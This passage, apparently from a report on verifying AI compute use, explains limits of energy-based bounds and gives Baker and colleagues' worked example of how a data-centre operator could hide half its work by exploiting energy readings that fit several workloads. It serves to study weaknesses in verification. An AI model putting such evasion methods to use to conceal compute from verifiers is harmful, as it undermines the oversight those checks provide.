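The calculation uses only total energy, so in principle the operator could vary power over time in any way that adds up to the same total. Real chips have limits on how fast their power and clock speed can change, and a verifier who modelled those limits might be able to lower β.

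There is also no facility-wide version of the bound. If every chip had the same energy ranges and used the same number format for its declared work, both limits would add up across the chips, and β* would stay the same. But a real data centre is likely to mix chips, formats and workloads behind shared power supplies and cooling, and the operator decides which work goes where.

Baker and colleagues give an example of how an operator could hide work when an energy reading fits more than one workload. Suppose the reading from one server is consistent with either 100 units of workload A or 200 of workload B, while the reading from another is consistent with either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator could run 200 units of B on the first server and 200 of A on the second, but report only 100 of A and 100 of B, hiding half of its work. The verifier could accept only explanations that assign workloads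 to servers efficiently. With thousands of servers and many workloads, there would be far more combinations, and nobody has yet calculated how much work an operator could hide among them.
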